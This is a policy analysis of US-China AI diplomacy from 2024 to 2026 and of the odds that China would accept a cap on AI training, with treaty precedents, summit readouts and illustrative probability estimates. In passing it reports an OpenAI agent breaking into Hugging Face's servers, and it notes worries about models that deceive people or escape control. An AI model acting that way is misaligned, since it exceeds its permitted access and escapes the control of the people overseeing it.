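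Beijing says it will negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons when conditions are "ripe", which means after governments agree on definitions. In November 2025, when 156 states voted at the United Nations for urgent work on a treaty, China abstained and the United States and Russia voted against. A year later, a conference in Geneva tried to start negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how those two countries weakened the proposal until "negotiate" became "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. Because they blocked it, nobody found out whether China would have accepted real negotiations.

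### A pattern with two exceptions

China has generally joined bans on weapons it did not depend on and resisted limits that would keep it in an inferior position. Readers can check that description against the table, which also includes the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Neither country has joined that treaty.

| What the agreement limits | Did China depend on it? | Would it leave China behind? | China | United States |
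|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Little | No | Joined | Joined |
| Chemical weapons | Little | No | Joined | Joined |
| Anti-personnel mines | Yes | No | Refused | Refused |
| Number of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Refused | Accepted limits with Moscow until 2026 |
| Nuclear tests | Yes | Yes | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified |
| CFCs | Yes | No | Joined | Joined |

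The test ban and the Montreal Protocol are exceptions. China gave up nuclear tests although it was behind, but only after finishing a last series of them, and the ban covered every country. It gave up CFCs although its factories depended on them, in return for money, extra time and access to substitutes. Both cases suggest that Beijing can accept limits it would otherwise refuse if the terms are right.

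The relevant precedent for AI depends on the kind of limit. A ceiling on training runs resembles the test ban because it would bind China and the United States equally. A freeze on chip stocks would preserve the American lead, so it is closer to the numerical nuclear limits that China has refused. The test ban is the more hopeful comparison, though training large models matters far more to China's economy than nuclear tests did.

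The American record is not clearly better, because Washington has accepted more limits than Beijing but has also withdrawn from more of them. It left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. It then left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. China has not withdrawn from any of the treaties in the table. In the earlier payoff model, the risk of American cheating greatly reduces the value of a cap. A Chinese official could reasonably add the risk that the next president would withdraw from the agreement.

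All these precedents help least in judging whether a violation of an AI cap would be discovered soon enough. About five years passed before anyone announced that CFC-11 emissions were rising, and the United States made its accusation about the 2020 test more than five years afterward. The ozone layer and the nuclear balance could survive such delays, but a cap on AI might not, because training methods improve so quickly.

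## Talks with the United States, 2024 to 2026

China's talks with the United States about AI are more direct evidence than the treaties it has joined or refused, which are only analogies for a limit on AI, because some of the officials who would negotiate such a limit have begun to meet. By early December 2026 the talks had produced a statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and a plan for a channel to report incidents, but no limit on what anyone may build. Neither government had publicly proposed one.

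### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the two delegations. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American one, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, with support from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration.

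Singer writes that the Americans had come to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". In their accounts of the talks, Washington mentioned China's misuse of AI and Beijing objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement, started no joint project and agreed on no rules.

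McGuire blames Beijing, saying it sent "diplomats who complained" about the chip controls. Diplomats did lead the Chinese team, but McGuire doesn't mention that it also included the four agencies that write and carry out China's AI policy. Geopolitechs suggests a less hostile reason for choosing diplomats to lead. Beijing seems to have treated the talks, like earlier climate talks, as a way to steady the whole relationship, so it put the officials who manage that relationship in charge.

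Washington did not pursue the channel either. A few months later it organised a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments mostly argued about chips.

### The nuclear understanding of November 2024

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries' leaders had agreed on any red line for AI.

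Neither leader gave up much, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The sentence states a principle and includes no inspections or penalties. It would allow AI to detect incoming missiles or advise the person who decides. McGuire calls it a sensible step but expects nuclear weapons to be "a class of one", because he sees no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up. Little cooperation had followed by May 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

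The understanding shows that Beijing will agree to a red line bilaterally with Washington, despite its stated preference for the United Nations. It is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept a cap, which would require China to give something up.

### Mythos and the return of official talks

In spring 2026 Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. The company gave access only to its own researchers and a small group of vetted outsiders, because most of the flaws it had found had not yet been fixed. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that the model put AI safety back on the diplomatic agenda. On 24 April an American Treasury official said that Trump and Xi would discuss AI at their coming summit, including the threat from non-state actors such as terrorists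 and criminals.

An American company had built the model, so it may seem odd that Washington's response was to approach Beijing. Geopolitechs offers three reasons:

- If Washington made American companies submit such models for review before release, Chinese companies would catch up unless Beijing did the same.
- Keeping Mythos away from hackers would achieve little if they could get an equivalent Chinese model. Amodei had said that China might be only six to twelve months behind.
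- The two governments might want to promise not to use such models against each other's civilian infrastructure.

The first reason resembles the argument for a mutual cap, in which each side would slow down only if the other did. But officials mainly feared that people would misuse AI, and a government can respond to that fear by restricting who may use a powerful model while continuing to build better ones. Mythos is therefore better evidence that a frightening model can get the two governments to talk than that it would get them to stop building more powerful models.

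The fear did not ease tensions between the two governments. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. China's foreign ministry announced the new talks on 19 May. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

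American officials confirmed this only in interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He said China was willing to talk because it was "substantially behind" the United States. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media later claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

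The summit committed the two governments to talk again and to nothing else.

### Unofficial dialogues

Experts from the two countries kept meeting while the official channel was idle. Diplomats call such meetings Track II when the participants are private citizens and Track 1.5 when some officials attend. In October 2025, the members of one group on the digital economy agreed that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone" (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026).

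Despite that agreement, the two sides differ widely on what AI safety means. The Geopolitechs article on Mythos, whose author has attended some of these meetings, reports that Chinese officials and industry figures were mainly concerned with existing problems, such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright in training data. Some Chinese experts asked why the United States, which has no national AI law, should lead the discussion. The Americans wanted to talk about models that might deceive people or escape their control, and a few suggested that both countries build an emergency shutdown switch into their most advanced systems.

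Chinese experts also worried that joint testing could be used to spy on Chinese companies. Many observers expected Beijing to reject any inspection that gave outsiders access to a model's weights, code and training data. American supporters of the talks did little to ease the worry about spying. In July, former American officials argued publicly that a dialogue would give Washington insight into China's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities", according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

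The unofficial meetings contributed to the official ones later that summer. Citing anonymous sources, Chen (2026) reports in the Reuters article *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track II dialogue, sounded out Chinese contacts about American proposals. In late August, participants in a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing discussed guardrails. Experts could use these unofficial channels to suggest a cap without committing either government, but nobody has reported that they have.

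### New York and Washington, September 2026

According to Chen's sources, the United States hoped to cooperate with China on monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI, and suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. It also planned to complain about distillation. Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed how important the talks were, and wanted them to be one of the main results of Xi's visit to Washington.

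That same week China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed G20 text that discourages governments from writing regulations specifically for AI. This counts against the view that China is pressing a reluctant United States for rules. The signing may have been a courtesy before the summit, and the principles do not stop China from regulating its own companies. Still, it shows that Beijing will endorse opposite positions within a few weeks when each suits the occasion, which is a reason to discount its statements in favor of rules too.

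Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, for the talks in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in a single sentence at the end of a report on trade. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The three officials Xinhua named all work on economic policy. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had advised both governments in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) to pair senior officials with technical experts to avoid repeating the Geneva talks.

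Putting AI into the trade talks also lets negotiators offer a concession on one subject in exchange for something on another. That might help if China wanted a reward for accepting a limit, but a dispute over tariffs could then hold up work on safety.

After Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from the White House text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

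| Subject | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
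| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts are so similar that the two sides probably agreed on the wording and then each substituted its preferred name for the technology. Given how Trump uses "super intelligence", the American title is not evidence that they negotiated about superintelligence. Beijing's list of eight results omits the agreement on terminology that the White House had claimed.

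Both texts promise an exchange of views, the least demanding kind of commitment. The incident channel could be more useful. A paper from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) warns that a government could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for a deliberate attack, especially when the two countries distrust each other. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

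Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Beijing hedged differently. Asked on 28 September whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo said China wanted to continue it but regarded the UN as the "main channel", as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported.

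### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue so far. He expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that he did not mention any commitment to slow AI development. A week later neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

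Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same week that Washington tightened its chip restrictions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the dispute over chips.

According to China's readout, published in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Earlier Chinese texts had used the second phrase, but in Shenzhen Xi said it to the president of the only country with more advanced AI than China's. He did not suggest how the two governments might ensure human control, or offer to restrict anything in China if the United States did the same.

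In the same readout, Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported his warning that regulation could hold back innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) was more hopeful, reporting that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. China's readout does not mention guardrails, and neither government has published a list of them.

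Bessent announced something more specific the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would require human involvement each time a drone selected a target. The second might require only that an officer approve an operation, and let the drones choose their own targets.

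If Beijing confirmed either version, McGuire would have been wrong to expect the nuclear understanding to remain the only one of its kind. But China's readout contains nothing about military decisions beyond the general line on human control, and Bessent, as Treasury secretary, does not run the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

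It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. It had not happened by 17 November, and neither China's readout from Shenzhen nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a separate session. Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

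### McGuire and Singer on what talks can achieve

McGuire and Singer, both writing before the Beijing summit, disagree about what China wants. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders fear falling further behind much more than they fear dangerous models, and use safety talks to seek access to American technology. He says Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that China has had no equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to change its mind. He therefore recommends limiting dialogue to safety and tightening export controls enough to extend the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that Beijing would then want limits on American AI, and would keep its side of a deal for fear of being caught cheating.

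This matches the earlier payoff calculation, in which a government that expects to lose the race gains most from a cap. But the same logic is a problem for McGuire's plan, because a longer lead would raise America's chance of winning and so give Washington less reason to accept limits just as Beijing became readier to sign. Many Chinese analysts already suspect that Washington's safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

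Washington tightened its chip controls the week of the November summit, but Xi still met Trump and asked for more coordination on AI. Xi had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, including a trade truce that was about to expire, so the episode shows only that chip restrictions need not stop the talks.

Singer, at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the conversation that failed in Geneva had become possible by 2026, because recognition of the most extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". His main evidence was the Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing. Xi's July speech and the *Qiushi* article have since strengthened his case, but the Geopolitechs account of the unofficial meetings weakens it, because Chinese participants were still talking mostly about chips and content rules in the month Singer wrote.

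Singer's proposal is also modest. He wants the two governments to compare methods of testing models, including how to organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave, while keeping sensitive techniques secret. He rejects trading chips for safety commitments and thinks a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable. A reader could accept everything Singer says about Chinese attitudes and still doubt that China would agree to a cap.

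Other American proposals are similar. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to exchange technical practice without negotiating, and would keep export controls and open-source policy off the agenda. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is the most ambitious. It expects one or two years of work to produce several small agreements rather than a single arms control treaty, starting with cyber and biological risks and possibly extending to recursive self-improvement and loss of control.

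### Which government has been the obstacle

The United States has been more reluctant than China to talk about AI since Trump returned to office. It let the official channel lapse for more than a year and left AI out of its list of results in May. Trump expressed doubts about guardrails in May and September and warned against regulation in November. China announced the dialogue first and pressed for it before the September summit, and even McGuire says China had long wanted one.

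However, Washington has made more of the specific proposals. American officials suggested sharing information about attacks and comparing tests before release. Beijing's known requests are broader (cooperation, human control and a role for the UN) or concern trade (an end to chip restrictions). A government can press hard for a dialogue because it wants safety, or because it wants a calmer relationship and a chance to complain about chips. Beijing's conduct in Geneva fits the second motive better, while its statements in 2026 fit either.

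Nobody has publicly asked China to accept a binding limit, so the talks do not show that China is the obstacle, or that the United States is the only one. As long as Trump opposes regulation, Xi can call for human control with little risk that Washington will propose a treaty in response. The public record is also incomplete, since each government chose what to publish in its readouts.

The incident channel could provide better evidence fairly soon. To make it work, Beijing would have to decide which failures Chinese laboratories must report to the state, then tell a rival when a Chinese model had done something dangerous. Washington would have to do the same for American companies. If one government settled those details and the other stalled, outsiders would learn which was willing to accept an obligation much less demanding than a cap.

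## Terms China would be likely to require, and a worked estimate

Beijing has never said what it would want in return for accepting a cap on AI. Its aims were unclear even for the September 2026 talks, which concerned much smaller steps. Shortly before the talks, Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's centre for international security, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda". The best guide to Beijing's likely terms is what officials, state media and Chinese experts have asked for on related questions.

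### Equal limits

The clearest demand for equal treatment came on 30 August 2026 from Yuyuantantian, a social media account that is affiliated with the state broadcaster and often signals official thinking. The post set two conditions, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Washington had to prove that American companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules it wanted for Chinese ones, and the two countries had to decide together which AI capabilities were "genuine security threats" and which were "mere technological competition".

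*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the United States has mostly met the condition about its own companies. The US government had already held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its testing framework. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. But the federal framework is secret, so Beijing can't check what American companies have to do.

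The same report mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is closer to a shared limit than anything in China's official texts, though it commits no one to regulation. The Center for American Progress also suggests that Beijing might want a limit because the Party probably believes its own laboratories are under control, and worries more that an American company under pressure from investors will release something uncontrollable. If so, Beijing would value a limit mainly as a restraint on American laboratories, and would insist on being able to audit them.

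### Relief from chip controls

Chinese leaders and companies have repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on their AI, according to McGuire. An article on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, argues that a full blockade on models, computing and technical standards would gravely threaten China's national security. A government that believed this would be unlikely to sign a safety treaty that left the blockade in place.

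Beijing might settle for less than full repeal. Around the time of the May 2026 summit, according to Fudan University, the United States approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. The total of about 750,000 chips would have equalled more than a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. Far fewer arrived, but the licences show that Washington can grant relief in limited amounts. A treaty could release chips in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was complying. Xiao asks for even less, only that neither side impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks, as Washington did in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

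### Civilian AI, poorer countries and the UN

Beijing would want to keep putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. Most treaty drafts already allow this, including the one by Scher and colleagues.

Access to AI for developing countries would be harder to settle, because China provides much of it through open-weight models. In 凤凰网's *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* (2026) ("Former US defence official hypes the 'China AI threat'"), Wang Yiwei of Renmin University says Chinese open models broke an American monopoly and stopped the United States from "harvesting" the rest of the world. If a treaty ended the release of new open models, Beijing would need to offer its partners something else, such as cheap access to approved models run from Chinese data centres.

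China would also want the UN involved. In September, CGTN's *China calls for global AI governance framework amid rapid advances* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry wanted AI governed through broad international cooperation. Taking a negotiated cap to the General Assembly could meet that demand.

### Inspection under Party rule

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Each country would set up a regulator, independent of its politicians, that could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute staff and dissolve companies. A published critique of the plan argues that China has no such regulators, because its agencies answer to the Party and face pressure from ministries, local governments and favoured companies. A Chinese regulator might begin by enforcing the treaty, then overlook an under-reported training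 run, and eventually help a laboratory hide what it was doing.

The critique is right about the institutions, but independence may matter less than ControlAI assumes. Dependent agencies can enforce a cap the leadership wants as ruthlessly as they stopped Ant Group's share sale, and a nominally independent agency would not help if the leadership didn't want one. The United States has no independent AI regulator either, since officials who answer to the president run its testing framework.

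The critique offers several remedies:

- **Ask for competence instead of independence.** China's civil nuclear regulators sit under Party-led ministries and still work with international inspectors. A treaty could require the same of an AI regulator.
- **Bypass local officials.** Beijing could send central inspection teams, as it did to curb air pollution. Foreign experts could observe local authorities while providing training and equipment, which is more polite than saying that nobody trusts them.
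- **Use the Party's own network.** Party committees inside companies could enforce the cap.
- **Record what the chips do.** Data centres could save copies of a model during training and keep logs that let inspectors check the work. This would help catch a laboratory that trained several models below the limit and then merged them.
- **Reward China for staying in.** Members could offer chips with built-in monitoring, a senior role in joint projects and a share of the profits from safe advanced AI.

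Most of these would help a leadership that meant to comply but could not fully control its companies and provinces. They would help less if the leadership itself decided to cheat, because a Party committee could organise concealment as efficiently as compliance. Records that foreigners can check, and benefits that Beijing would lose by cheating, are better protection against that.

### What Washington would find hardest

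Chip relief would be the hardest term for Washington to accept. McGuire compares it to helping the Soviet Union build nuclear weapons. If the treaty later collapsed, China would have more chips for the race that followed. Staged relief would reduce this risk but not remove it, because China would keep the chips already delivered.

The demand to define security threats jointly could cause almost as much trouble, though it looks milder, because Beijing could use a shared definition to dispute the national security case for chip controls. Mutual inspection would also be difficult, because Chinese inspectors would enter data centres that hold the models Washington is trying to keep from China. Protecting civilian AI and giving the UN a ceremonial role would be much easier for the United States to accept.

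Washington has also given a reason for not negotiating at all. On 8 September 2026 Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress points out that this leaves open whether Chinese cooperation would change American policy.

### A staged estimate

Suppose Washington did offer China an equal cap on training, with inspections. The cap would work only if China accepted the idea in principle, the two governments agreed on terms, and China then complied. Each probability below assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. All the numbers are illustrative.

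| Case | Accepts in principle | Agree on terms | Complies | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | About 10% |
| High | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |

The middle case gives acceptance even odds because Beijing has neither rejected a cap nor proposed one. It assigns a low probability to agreement on terms because of the dispute over chips, and a fairly high probability to compliance because a cap would cover only a few laboratories and large sites.

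The middle case also separates the three claims in the objection. China refuses outright in 50% of cases, accepts the principle but the governments fail to agree on terms in 35%, and signs and cheats in 4.5%. Cheating accounts for few of the failures mainly because few attempts produce a treaty, but once one was signed, a 30% chance of cheating would be a serious problem.

To see which stage matters most, change one probability at a time and keep the other two at their middle values.

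| Stage changed | Result with the low value | Result with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts in principle | 4% | 17% |
| Agree on terms | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Complies | 7.5% | 13.5% |

The result is most sensitive to agreement on terms, followed closely by acceptance in principle. Agreement on terms depends as much on Washington as on Beijing, so citing the 10% as the chance that "China would comply" wrongly attributes some American refusals to China.

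The stages also affect each other. Suppose dropping on-site inspections raised the chance of agreement to 0.5 but cut the chance of compliance to 0.5. The overall figure would rise from 10.5% to 12.5%, but the treaty wouldn't necessarily be better, because half of the treaties signed would fail.

Compliance also becomes less likely the longer a treaty has to last. If China had a 70% chance of complying in each five-year period, its chance of complying for the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* proposes would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. That would lower the middle-case estimate to less than 4%.

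### How to count the evidence

Many arguments about China are lists of statements, and a long list can seem much stronger than it is. We can measure its strength with Bayes' rule, which starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by how many times more likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Take a reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing is willing to accept a cap in principle, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader finds five encouraging statements, each 1.5 times likelier if Beijing is willing. If the statements are independent, the odds become

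1/4 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 1.9

which is a probability of about 65%. But officials repeat approved language, such as the call for AI to remain under human control. If five such statements all repeat one decision about wording, they are really one signal. Even if that signal is twice as likely from a willing Beijing, the odds become only 1/4 × 2, a probability of 33%.

With the middle values for the later stages, the chance of a working cap would be about 14% in the first calculation and 7% in the second, so counting one signal five times doubles the final estimate.

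Sceptics can also make the mistake of treating repeated statements as independent evidence. Five independent hostile statements of the same strength would cut a 20% probability to about 3%, but a single hostile signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 would cut it only to 11%. Complaints about chip controls are as repetitive as calls for human control and should count for about as little.

Quoting only one side's evidence is a separate error. If the encouraging and hostile signals are equally strong, they cancel out and the estimate returns to 20%. Someone who reads only MIRI's memo will reach 33%, and someone who reads only the attacks on American companies will reach 11%, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

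What China says and does also depends on which part of the state is involved. In September, Ambassador Xie Feng said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). A month earlier, the Yuyuantantian post described American control proposals as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. An ambassador in Washington and a state media account have different jobs, so the contrast doesn't necessarily mean that Xi had changed his mind. Different people would also dominate each stage of a deal. Xi could accept the principle, but the industry ministry would fight over the terms and provincial officials could undermine compliance.

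China's willingness to accept limits can also change. As China makes better chips, it will depend less on foreign suppliers and have less to lose by leaving a treaty. An accident could make China more willing to accept limits. Xiao notes that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu helped contain the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's servers, and takes this as a reason for China and the United States to cooperate. Any estimate should have a date and will need revising when the chip supply, the leadership or the record of accidents changes.

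### What forecasters expect

In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. They made this forecast before the September and November summits.

Other forecasts are for different commitments or dates:

| Event | Date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development before 2030 | October 2024 | 20% |
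| The same | July 2025 | 19% |
| The same | August 2025 | 16% |
| Both countries sign such a treaty before 2030 | January 2025 | 35% |
| An enforced international moratorium on frontier AGI before 2034 | March 2026 | 23% |

The first two rows come from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), and the August figure comes from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. A treaty that only monitored AI would count, so these are not forecasts of a cap. The question about signing, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, should get a higher figure because countries can sign treaties without ratifying them, as the US and China did with the nuclear test ban. But the gap is large, and only 19 people had answered. The moratorium figure comes from Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*,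 a thinly traded play-money market.

The 9% forecast draws on the most forecasters and is closest to the question here, but it also depends on whether the United States makes an offer at all. In the middle case, if the United States makes a serious offer, there is a 15% chance that China accepts in principle and the two sides agree on terms. An overall chance of 9% would then require a 60% chance of such an offer before 2029, which seems too high given Trump's opposition to regulation. The forecasters may have thought China was more likely to agree than the middle case assumes, or expected an agreement looser than a cap to count.

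### Offers that would test Beijing

Washington could learn more by making offers than by interpreting speeches. Xiao suggests several modest ones, including emergency contact points and agreed categories of infrastructure that should be off limits to AI cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to produce an emergency channel, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing development, a promise to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement from the two presidents about loss of control. By December the governments had agreed on the channel and further talks, but not on the other items.

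A 2025 article, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, proposed admitting China to the international network of AI safety institutes. The table combines these ideas with steps from the draft by Scher and colleagues, ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

| Offer to Beijing | What "yes" would reveal | What "no" would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name contacts and define a reportable incident | Little, since it already agreed to a channel | It may want talks only for appearances |
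| List infrastructure that neither side will attack with AI | It will restrict its own hackers, at least on paper | It values the option of attacking more than protection |
| Define a "genuine security threat" together | It can separate loss of control from trade disputes | Its August demand was probably a debating point |
| Join the safety institutes' network and publish research on controlling AI | Its experts may share methods with foreigners | It fears spying, or doubts the risk |
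| Give notice of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | It accepts a number and some disclosure | Secrecy matters more than reassurance |
| Let each side inspect one civilian data centre | Party rule is compatible with foreign inspectors | A cap would have to rely on remote monitoring |
| Sign an equal, time-limited cap with staged chip relief | It would accept a binding limit | The claim that China would refuse is probably right |

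A test is useful only if a willing government and an unwilling one would answer differently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Beijing is willing, and that a willing Beijing would agree to name contacts 95% of the time and an unwilling one 80% of the time. A "yes" then raises the chance that Beijing is willing to only 23%, but a "no" cuts it to 6%. If a willing Beijing would accept a trial inspection 60% of the time and an unwilling one 10%, a "yes" raises the chance from the same 20% to 60%, while a "no" cuts it to 10%. Beijing's answer is therefore most informative when it refuses an easy proposal or accepts a demanding one. For the same reason, the reported agreement to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, which AsiaOne covered, is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept a cap.

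People will be tempted to reinterpret Beijing's answers to fit what they already believed. To prevent this, someone could ask forecasters beforehand how likely Beijing is to accept each offer. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2024) describes a similar project, in which professional forecasters judged the chances of confidence-building measures between the United States and China on AI and nuclear weapons.

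MacCarthy and Schonander, who want technical exchange without negotiation, criticise McGuire for treating the dialogue as a step towards arms control. If Chinese officials thought every technical exchange was a test of whether they would accept a cap, they might share less. Washington could avoid this by keeping the existing dialogue technical and making the offers that involve larger concessions through a Track II group or a presidential envoy.

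The offers would also test the United States, because a refusal would count strongly against China only if the offer bound American laboratories equally, included some relief from chip export controls and came from a president prepared to sign it.
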